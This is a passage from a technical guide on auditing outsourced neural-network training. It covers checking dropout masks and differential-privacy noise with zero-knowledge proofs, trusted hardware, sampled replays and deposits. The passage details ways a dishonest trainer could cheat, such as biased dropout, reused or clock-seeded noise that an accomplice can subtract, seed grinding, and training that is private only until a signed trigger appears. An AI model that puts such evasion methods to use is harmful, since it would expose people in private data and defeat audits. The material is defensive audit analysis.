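*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that the finished model is close to the best possible one, without proving how it was trained. This would avoid the problem of random operations, but it seems a poor defence against biased dropout. A large network can reach nearly the same overall error with many different sets of weights, including those that the neuron separation attack produces.

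### Trusted hardware

The other way to keep the data private is to trust a chip that has a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the processor that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. The chip can also use a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the program. The auditor checks the signature without seeing the data.

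Yuan and colleagues suggest a smaller version of this idea, in which only the random number generator runs on protected hardware. It signs its numbers, and the trainer uses them to make the masks. This has the same gap as a verifiable random function, because the training program can request signed numbers and then apply a different mask. It can also request several sets and keep the best one, unless the device numbers each draw and the contract specifies which draw belongs to which step. If the device uses physical noise, nobody can regenerate its output from a seed, so the trainer would have to store about 15 gigabytes of random numbers for the example layer, at four bytes each, or have the device sign the finished masks, which take 460 megabytes.

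If the whole job runs on a protected GPU, the attested program generates the masks, applies them and updates the weights, so the trainer can't substitute a mask without breaking the hardware's protection. The program can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and doesn't have to prove each calculation. The slowdown from the protection depends on the job, so an owner should time a few hundred steps with and without it before signing a contract.

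The auditor still has to know what the attested program does. If someone installed a corrupted dropout library before the chip identified the program, the attestation will identify the corrupted version. To detect this, the auditor needs to build the program from clean source code and compare the result with the attested version. Akgül and colleagues add that trusted hardware alone can't establish which data the trainer used or whether the updates followed the agreed rules. The owner can reduce this problem by having the program hash the data, starting weights, seed and finished model, and include those hashes in the signed statement. The trainer could still run the protected job several times and deliver the result it prefers, unless somebody else fixed the seed.

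Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs of these chips, and that chips made specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They are concerned with international agreements, in which one country may not trust another's manufacturers. A company that already buys its GPUs from one of these manufacturers may be willing to trust it for auditing dropout as well.

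Physical access is a bigger concern for an owner, because the hardware sits in the trainer's building. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a network card that attests to its own software a weaker way to monitor network traffic than a device the auditor installs, since an attacker might tamper with the card's software or its supply chain. By the same reasoning, protected GPUs are a reasonable defence against a rogue employee who can change the software but not the machines, but a weaker one against a dishonest provider.

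## Checking privacy noise that must stay secret

An owner who trains on medical records may have to guarantee that nobody can tell from the finished model whether a particular patient's record was used. Differentially private training provides this guarantee by adding random noise to every update. The auditor must verify that the trainer added enough noise but can't ask for the seed, because anyone who has it can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

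### How the noise hides one person

*Differential privacy* limits how much a single record can change the probability of any result. If two datasets D and D′ differ by one record, then for every set of possible models S,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch. It *clips* any gradient longer than an agreed limit C, shrinking it to that length. Then it adds the clipped gradients together, adds noise z and divides by B:

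clipped gradient = gᵢ × min(1, C / length of gᵢ)

noisy gradient = (sum of the clipped gradients + z) / B

Each entry of z comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the *noise multiplier*. Clipping limits what one person can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution.

In a model with one weight, C = 1 and σ = 1.1, a batch of four examples might have gradients of 0.4, −0.2, 0.8 and 3.0. Clipping reduces the last one to 1.0, so the sum is 2.0. If the noise is −0.7, the noisy sum is 1.3, and dividing by four gives a noisy gradient of 0.325.

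An attacker who knows the first three examples can subtract their total of 1.0 from the noisy sum, leaving 0.3. The fourth person may have contributed 1.0 with noise of −0.7, or nothing with noise of 0.3. The second explanation is only about 1.2 times as likely as the first, so the attacker learns little. An attacker who also has the seed can regenerate the noise of −0.7, subtract it and find that the fourth person contributed exactly 1.0.

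The seed also helps an attacker who has only the finished model. If the attacker knows everyone else's data, they can replay the training with and without the person's record and see which run reproduces the delivered weights. An auditor would use the same replay to clear an honest trainer.

Batch selection has to stay secret too. The usual calculation of ε assumes that nobody outside knows which steps used a person's record.

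### Why a trainer might cheat

Noise makes the model less accurate, so a trainer who wants good results has a reason to add less of it. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, list several ways to weaken the privacy protection, including weaker clipping, a smaller noise scale σ, noise at only some of the steps, and reused or predictable noise. They also cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with the protection switched off.

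Reused noise can be hard to notice. For example, if the trainer adds z at one step and −z at the next, each value has the correct distribution, but the two nearly cancel out in the finished model. An accomplice who can predict the noise can also subtract it, while the model still looks private to everyone else.

Inadequate privacy noise harms the people in the data but not necessarily the owner, who may be happy with a more accurate model. The audit may therefore have to convince a regulator or the public. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that a dishonest party can use the noise as an alibi, since revealing it would defeat its purpose. They solved this problem for simple counts by combining private and public randomness in a zero-knowledge proof.

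### Proving the noise at every step

Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, in *VeriDP*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to DP-SGD. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret number k. The seed for each step is

seed = k XOR H(commitment to k, job name, step, batch number, hash of the dataset),

where XOR is the digit-by-digit combination used earlier in commit-and-reveal. The trainer then proves that it used this seed, took every example from the committed dataset, calculated and clipped the gradients correctly, averaged them, added the right noise and updated the weights. Each proof builds on the previous one, so the auditor checks only the last.

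To make the noise, the proved program turns the seed into two fractions U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and applies the *Box–Muller transform*:

noise = σ × C × √(−2 ln U₁) × cos(2πU₂)

With U₁ = 0.817, U₂ = 0.5 and σ × C = 1.1, this gives the −0.7 in the example. The auditor learns that the trainer did this calculation, but does not learn k, the fractions or the result.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues timed the system on one core of an Intel i7 processor. Their figures imply batches of 32 images, so each run covers 640 images.

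| Network and data | Weights | Time to prove 20 batches | Part spent generating noise | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 5.9 seconds | 2.4 milliseconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 5.0 milliseconds |

The final proof is about 4 kilobytes in every case. At the ResNet-18 speed, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 4.7 days.

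These times may not cover everything the protocol is supposed to prove. The evaluation lists four proofs per batch, for clipping, averaging, noise and the weight update, but none for calculating the gradients. Without that proof, a trainer could put one person's data into all 32 gradients, when the noise is only meant to hide one gradient. The times for noise also look surprisingly short. ResNet-18 needs about 223 million noise values for 20 batches, so the reported time allows less than a millionth of a second for each value.

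The published formula also differs from standard DP-SGD. It adds the noise after dividing by the batch size B, which makes the noise B times as large. In the one-weight example, the average is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which moves the weight the wrong way. The larger noise would protect privacy but could ruin the model, and the evaluation does not report accuracy. The contract should state the whole formula, not just σ.

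The published steps also don't prove that the trainer drew each batch at random. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't certify the privacy accounting, so the auditor has to calculate ε.

The trainer can also search for a favorable seed, because it knows everything that goes into the hash and can try many values of k before committing to one. This would barely reduce the amount of noise. The smallest network draws about 2 million noise values in 20 steps, and the best of a million seeds would make their overall size only about 0.2% smaller. But a trainer could still look for a seed that gives a more accurate model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest adding a value from a public beacon to the hash, which solves the problem if the beacon publishes the value after the trainer has committed to k.

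However, no proof can show that k is secret. The proofs all remain valid even if the trainer picks a k that somebody can guess or gives it to an accomplice.

### Combining secret and public random numbers

In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) generate the noise from both secret and public randomness. The trainer commits to a string of secret random bits before the verifier supplies a public string. The XOR of the two strings selects a path through a binary tree with a noise value at the end of each branch. Unlike in ordinary commit-and-reveal, the trainer keeps its bits secret and proves that it used them correctly. This prevents the trainer from choosing the noise and the verifier from calculating it.

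The public bits can come from NIST's beacon, which publishes 512 bits every minute. Anyone who trusts the beacon can then check the record of the exchange without trusting a particular auditor. Mixing in other beacons protects against a single corrupted one. The software that Bell and colleagues tested doesn't yet support public checking, because the public can't check the commitments it uses.

Their other innovation is to avoid proving every training step. They restrict the method to *convex* problems, such as logistic regression, where a sufficiently small gradient shows that the weights are close to optimal. Each phase of training uses half as many examples as the one before. In each phase, the trainer finds good weights by any method, proves that the gradient is small enough, and adds noise once. Training on a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples of 784 numbers each, requires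 16 phases, 60,000 gradient checks and 12,544 noise values.

Bell and colleagues' verification took about three hours on a laptop. An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, took about 100 hours to prove DP-SGD for a similar task, though on different hardware. Bell and colleagues report that verification requires fewer gradients than training, but training took less than 20 seconds on a GPU because it didn't need any cryptography.

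The method doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks, although an owner could use it to fine-tune only the last layer of one.

### Generating the noise in protected hardware

For larger models, Ge and colleagues use a protected area of an ordinary server processor to generate the noise and update the weights, while an unprotected GPU calculates and clips the gradients. The protected program checks the GPU by redoing some of its calculations. Fine-tuning language models this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training, whereas it took 8 to 9.2 times as long when the protected processor did everything.

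The trainer can't choose or predict the noise in this design, but it can probably work out each value afterwards, because it knows the gradients it submitted and sees the updated weights.

The privacy guarantee is weaker than a full proof would give, because Ge and colleagues tolerate up to 50 false steps in a run. In their tests, 50 false steps improved accuracy by less than one point on most tasks and by 2.3 points at most, so a trainer who only wants a better model gains little. The false steps could do much more harm if the trainer wants to expose someone, because by the paper's worst-case formula, 50 of them out of 5,000 steps on a dataset of 50,000 examples would multiply ε by about 10,000, leaving practically no guarantee for the person targeted.

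### Weak generators in privacy libraries

An honest trainer can also make the noise predictable by using the wrong random number generator. Privacy noise needs a *cryptographically secure* generator, which means nobody can feasibly work out its past or future outputs from the ones they have seen. Ordinary generators aren't designed for this. An attacker who sees enough output from Mersenne Twister, PyTorch's generator on CPUs, can recover its internal state.

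Prabhu and colleagues found that most of the privacy libraries they examined either lack a secure generator or don't use one by default:

| Library | What it does |
|---|---|
| Opacus (for PyTorch) | Offers a secure generator but leaves it off by default |
| TensorFlow Privacy | Has no secure generator; seeds the noise for combined updates from the system clock by default |
| JAX Privacy | Has no secure generator; the user has to supply the seed |
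| FedML-AI | Uses PyTorch's ordinary generator, which users can't replace without editing the source code |

*Opacus* (2021) describes its `secure_mode` setting as slower but safe for both the noise and the choice of batches. It recommends leaving the setting off during development and switching it on for the final training run. An owner may find it difficult to switch on. Prabhu and colleagues report that the secure generator hasn't been updated since 2021 and takes extra effort to use with newer versions of PyTorch and Opacus. They had to build it from source.

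Clock-based seeds are especially risky in *federated learning*, where many participants train on their own data and a server combines their updates. TensorFlow Federated takes its noise from TensorFlow Privacy. The seed is based on the server's start time and increases predictably each round. A participant who can guess the start time to within ten seconds has to try only 10 million seeds, one for each microsecond. At a thousand seeds per second, that takes less than three hours. The participant can then remove the noise from every round.

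*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends that reviewers look for a secure random number generator, and that programs never save seeds or read them from a configuration file. Generators that run in parallel also need different seeds. If two machines add identical noise, subtracting one result from the other removes it.

These rules conflict with the usual advice for a reproducible audit. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that IBM's diffprivlib uses a secure random source if the user gives no seed, but switches to NumPy's ordinary generator if the user supplies one. An owner who insists on a fixed seed for the audit would therefore turn off the secure source.

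Even a secure generator doesn't exactly satisfy the mathematical definition of differential privacy, because that definition allows an attacker unlimited computing power. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) notes that virtually all implementations therefore protect only against attackers with limited computing power. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) proposes physical randomness for data that must stay private indefinitely. For most owners, this gap is a minor concern compared with a seed that somebody can find in three hours.

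### Why statistical audits miss a predictable generator

A statistical privacy audit runs the mechanism many times on two datasets that differ by one record. If the results differ more than ε and δ allow, the auditor reports a violation. This can expose missing noise or a σ that is much too small.

The audit can't detect whether an attacker knows the seed, because it compares the distributions of results, and predictable noise can have exactly the right distribution. The −0.7 in the one-weight example could just as plausibly come from a generator seeded with the system clock as from a secure one. An attacker who knows the seed can work out the exact noise in a particular result.

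Prabhu and colleagues confirmed this with an auditing tool called DeltaSiege. They tested Opacus's noise at six privacy settings, with ten runs each. With Opacus's protection against rounding attacks on, the tool reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with the secure generator and 32 of 60 with the ordinary one. With that protection off, it reported violations in 59 and 60 runs, respectively. The tool was evidently responding to rounding problems rather than to the choice of generator.

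Bell and colleagues prove a broader limit. A dishonest trainer can offer a service that trains privately unless the submitted data contains a message digitally signed with the trainer's secret key. An auditor who can't forge the signature will never trigger the non-private training, however many datasets they try.

The auditor therefore has to inspect the code and the source of the seed. They can also test for particular mistakes, such as seeding the generator from the clock. If they can run the mechanism on data with a known answer, they can subtract that answer from the output to get the noise, then check whether any seed from around the start time reproduces it.

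### Keeping the secret seeds separate

The trainer can usually give the auditor the seed for dropout, because the masks don't depend on anyone's data and disclosing them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* requires a secure generator only for the random operations that the privacy calculation relies on, and dropout isn't one of them.

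A job that uses both dropout and privacy noise must not derive them from the same disclosed master seed, because an auditor who receives the seed to check the dropout masks could also compute the noise. The contract should specify a master seed for dropout and the starting weights, which the auditor may see, and a separate secret source for the noise and batch selection. The trainer should also omit image numbers from any mask log it hands over, because they reveal which records were in each batch.

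## Deciding how many training steps to check

Replaying a whole job takes about as much compute as the original training, and proving a single dropout mask for the example layer would take hours. Auditors of large jobs therefore check a random sample of steps. The sample size they need depends mainly on how many steps the trainer has to tamper with to do damage.

### The chance of catching a dishonest trainer

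Suppose a run has n steps, the trainer cheated at k of them, and the auditor picks q different steps at random. If checking a bad step always exposes it, the probability of catching the trainer is

P = 1 − C(n − k, q) / C(n, q),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only honest steps. Xia and colleagues use this formula for *ReplayAudit*. When q is a small part of n, the result is close to 1 − (1 − q/n)ᵏ.

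The CIFAR-10 job has 12 epochs of 352 steps, so n = 4,224. An auditor who checks about 1% or 10% of the steps has these chances:

| Bad steps | 42 steps checked | 422 steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 99.998% |
| 352 (one epoch) | 97.5% | Almost 100% |
| 4,224 (all) | 100% | 100% |

For a 95% chance of catching the trainer, the auditor needs to check roughly 3n/k steps, where n is the number of steps in the run and k is the number of bad ones. That is about 125 steps if 100 are bad. If only one is bad, the approximation no longer holds and the auditor has to check 95% of the run, so they might as well replay all of it.

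Most of the dropout attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested act continually. Min activation changes every mask and neuron separation changes nearly every mask, so even one check should expose either attack. Sample dropping acts only when the batch contains an image of the target class. On CIFAR-100, that is about 72% of steps, and the chance that 42 random checks miss all of those steps is about 3 in 10²⁴. Shumailov and colleagues did lasting damage by reordering the data in a single epoch, and 42 checks would catch that attack 97.5% of the time.

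Random sampling would probably miss a blind attack confined to one batch. Comparing every recorded mask with the one the agreed seed generates would catch it with little compute, if the log is genuine. A trainer who edits the weights directly could also do all the damage in one step. Such an edit would probably move the weights unusually far, so the auditor should replay the steps with the largest weight changes as well as the random sample.

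### Why the trainer must commit first

The trainer has to commit to every checkpoint and the final model before anyone draws the sample of steps to check. A trainer who knew which 42 steps the auditor would check could do those honestly and cheat at the other 4,182. Even if the sample stayed secret until training ended, a trainer who hadn't committed to the checkpoints could still replace those around the chosen steps with ones that looked honestly computed.

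Su and colleagues calculate the seed for the sample as

audit seed = H("audit", hash of the final model, hash of the checkpoints, public random value),

where the public value appears only after the trainer has published the hashes. Without that value, the trainer could calculate the sample itself, make a harmless change to a checkpoint if the sample included a bad step, and try again. With 100 bad steps, 36% of samples contain none of them, so the trainer would need about three attempts.

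Xia and colleagues' design uses the first drand beacon value published after the auditor acknowledges the sealed records. They warn that this fails if the trainer can seal several versions and choose among them after seeing the random value. Their prototype drew random numbers locally instead of using the beacon.

Each checkpoint also has to include the state of the random number generator, the optimizer's state and the position in the data. If it stored only the weights, a replay of honest training could draw different dropout masks and fail the check.

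### What each check costs

An auditor can start a replay only from a step where the trainer saved a checkpoint. Xia and colleagues saved one every five steps and replayed from the nearest earlier one, sometimes checking the previous interval too. In their 100-step run, the auditor drew ten steps and found a false report at the eighth one it checked. By then the program had replayed 34 steps, including repeats. This took 145 seconds, and the training took 363, so checking 8% of the steps took 40% as long as the training.

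Making training exactly replayable also slows every step, however few the auditor checks. In Xia and colleagues' tests, deterministic calculation and record-keeping made each training step take 13.4% to 49.9% longer for a model with 7 billion weights and 18.4% to 78.6% longer for one with 1.5 billion, with the largest slowdowns on the longest text sequences. Deterministic calculation caused nearly all of the slowdown.

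Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of checks by directing 80% of them at the 15% of steps with the most unusual reports. When five steps used four times the agreed learning rate, the auditor needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them, compared with 37 under random sampling, and the audit took 49% less time. When the trainer instead skipped five updates, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%, so the auditor needed 46 checks for the same chance, and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling.

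These numbers were calculated using knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Nobody seems to have tested whether biased dropout masks make a step's report look unusual, so uniform random sampling is the safer choice.

### Checking long intervals

Su and colleagues' system, OVIG, samples intervals and uses its gradient limits to allow for rounding error. They estimate the computation needed to audit the million-step fine-tuning job described earlier, where saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps cuts storage 1,996-fold and divides the run into 500 intervals. Five auditors each replay the same 25 intervals, or 5% of the run, which adds 14.3% to the total computation. Checking 5% of the run as separate single steps would raise the total to 16.5 times the computation of unverified training, because the auditors would have to load and authenticate so many checkpoints.

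The 14.3% figure looks low. Five auditors who each repeat 5% of the run redo 25% of the training in total, so 14.3% would be right only if a replayed step took little more than half as long as an original one. An owner should plan for 25%.

Long intervals also make concentrated cheating harder to catch. If 100 bad steps all fall in one interval, auditors who check 5% of the intervals have a 5% chance of selecting it. If they checked 5% of the individual steps instead, they would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one bad step. If the bad steps are scattered across the run, the sampled intervals will almost certainly include some, but an interval with a single substituted mask might still pass the gradient limits.

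### Letting the trainer's machine do the replays

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replays to the trainer's machine, where a protected program runs them and produces a certificate for the auditor. At every update, the program records hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after. It then repeats the update with a probability of 1% and compares the results.

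To save time, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a set of fixed random directions, an operation called a *projection*, and hashes the much smaller result instead of all the weights. Suppose a row has two weights, 2 and 1, and the only direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Changing one weight alone always changes this number, but changing the weights to 2.8 and 0.4 leaves it at 2. With m directions, a change that doesn't affect the projection has to alter at least m + 1 weights in the same row.

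Liu and Sharma prove that a certificate with k bad updates has at most about a 0.99ᵏ chance of passing, or 37% for 100 bad updates, if the changes show up in the projection or the optimizer's state. The guarantee is far weaker for changes that the projection misses, because the replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight. If such a change altered 1,000 of 100 million weights, the guaranteed chance of catching it would be only about 1 in 10 million per bad update.

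A substituted dropout mask is unlikely to stay hidden in this way. It changes the gradient and, with most optimizers, therefore the running averages, which the replay compares in full.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the 2-billion-weight model on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This setup suits the method because the program can copy data while the GPUs wait for each other, so fine-tuning on one GPU may slow down more. The program detected added, removed and replaced training text at close to the predicted rates, but they report no test with substituted dropout masks.

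The program treats random seeds as part of either the training state or the batch, and converts the training step into a function with no other changing inputs, so a replay generates the same masks. The owner still has to check the seeds against the agreed formula, because a certificate can be valid even if the trainer picked the seed.

Unlike the sampling methods above, this one determines, as soon as the trainer commits to a step, whether that step will be checked. The trainer can't change the step afterwards, but it can abandon a run that fails a check and start again. Liu and Sharma therefore require the auditor to register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure. They say a cheating trainer would need about 100 full training runs to get a valid certificate. That is roughly right if each run has 460 bad steps, but a trainer with only one bad step would usually succeed on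 the first attempt, because that step has a 99% chance of not being checked.

The method depends on the trainer being unable to forge, copy or modify the checking program, even though it runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code to make it hard to understand. An AI coding agent failed to forge a certificate in eight hours, but Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional security audit. A dishonest trainer would have much more time and a financial reason to succeed. Running the checks in a zero-knowledge virtual machine would remove the need for this assumption but be slower.

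### How large a deposit has to be

A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the trainer pays a deposit before the job and loses it, along with its fee, if any sampled interval fails. Let p be the probability of detection, R the fee, L the deposit, S the money saved by cheating and V the value of successful cheating to the trainer. If honest trainers never fail the audit, honesty pays better when

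p × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V.

The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

Suppose the fee is $1,000 and the 4,224 steps cost the trainer $800 to run. Skipping one step saves about 19 cents, but a 1% chance of losing the fee costs $10 on average, so the trainer has no reason to skip it, even without a deposit.

Biasing a dropout mask saves no computation, so S = 0 and everything depends on V. If a competitor would pay the trainer $10,000 for a damaged model, and the audit has a 1% chance of detecting the damage, then

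0.01 × (1,000 + L) > 0.99 × 10,000

L > $989,000.

Few trainers would accept such a deposit for a $1,000 job. If the attack needed 100 bad steps, 42 checks would raise the detection probability to 63.6%, and a deposit of about $4,700 would be enough. Checking more steps is therefore usually cheaper than demanding a huge deposit. In Su and colleagues' example, raising the audited share from 1% to 5% lowers the required deposit from $2,436 to $493.

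False rejections make deposits less effective because honest trainers sometimes lose their deposits too. If the audit wrongly rejects a share f of honest trainers, p − f replaces p on the left side. With p = 1% and Su and colleagues' assumed f of 0.5%, the required deposit doubles to about $1.98 million. If f is as large as p, no deposit can make honesty pay better.

Su and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants to maximise their profit. But a saboteur who values the damage more than any sum they could lose will accept the risk. A rogue employee may lose nothing, because the deposit belongs to the employer, although that gives the employer a reason to supervise its staff. The penalty must also be enforceable, and Xia and colleagues note that they didn't test a working escrow arrangement.

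### Choosing a method

For a small job whose data the auditor is allowed to see, the best choice is to replay the whole run exactly, which also catches an attack on a single batch. For a large job, the owner can compare every recorded mask and exactly replay a random sample of steps. Tolerant replay is useful when the auditor can't get the same type of GPU. Proofs are worth considering only when the auditor isn't allowed to see the data or weights, and the published proof for dropout still has to be connected to the delivered model.

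| Method | What the auditor must see | What it costs | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded masks | Masks and image numbers; labels or activations for some tests | Mostly storage: 460 megabytes for the CIFAR-100 layer, petabytes for the largest models | How unlikely the pattern is in honest training, if the log is genuine |
| Exact replay | Code, data, seeds and checkpoints | About 2% to 79% more training time on matching GPUs, plus the replayed steps | The disputed step, by recomputing it and comparing hashes |
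| Tolerant replay | The same as for exact replay | Calibration, plus about 14% to 25% for five auditors who each check 5% | Whether the difference exceeds limits agreed in advance |
| Proofs | Hashes and the proof; the published dropout proof also reveals the seed | Hours per step for the example layer | The proof itself, without seeing the data or weights |
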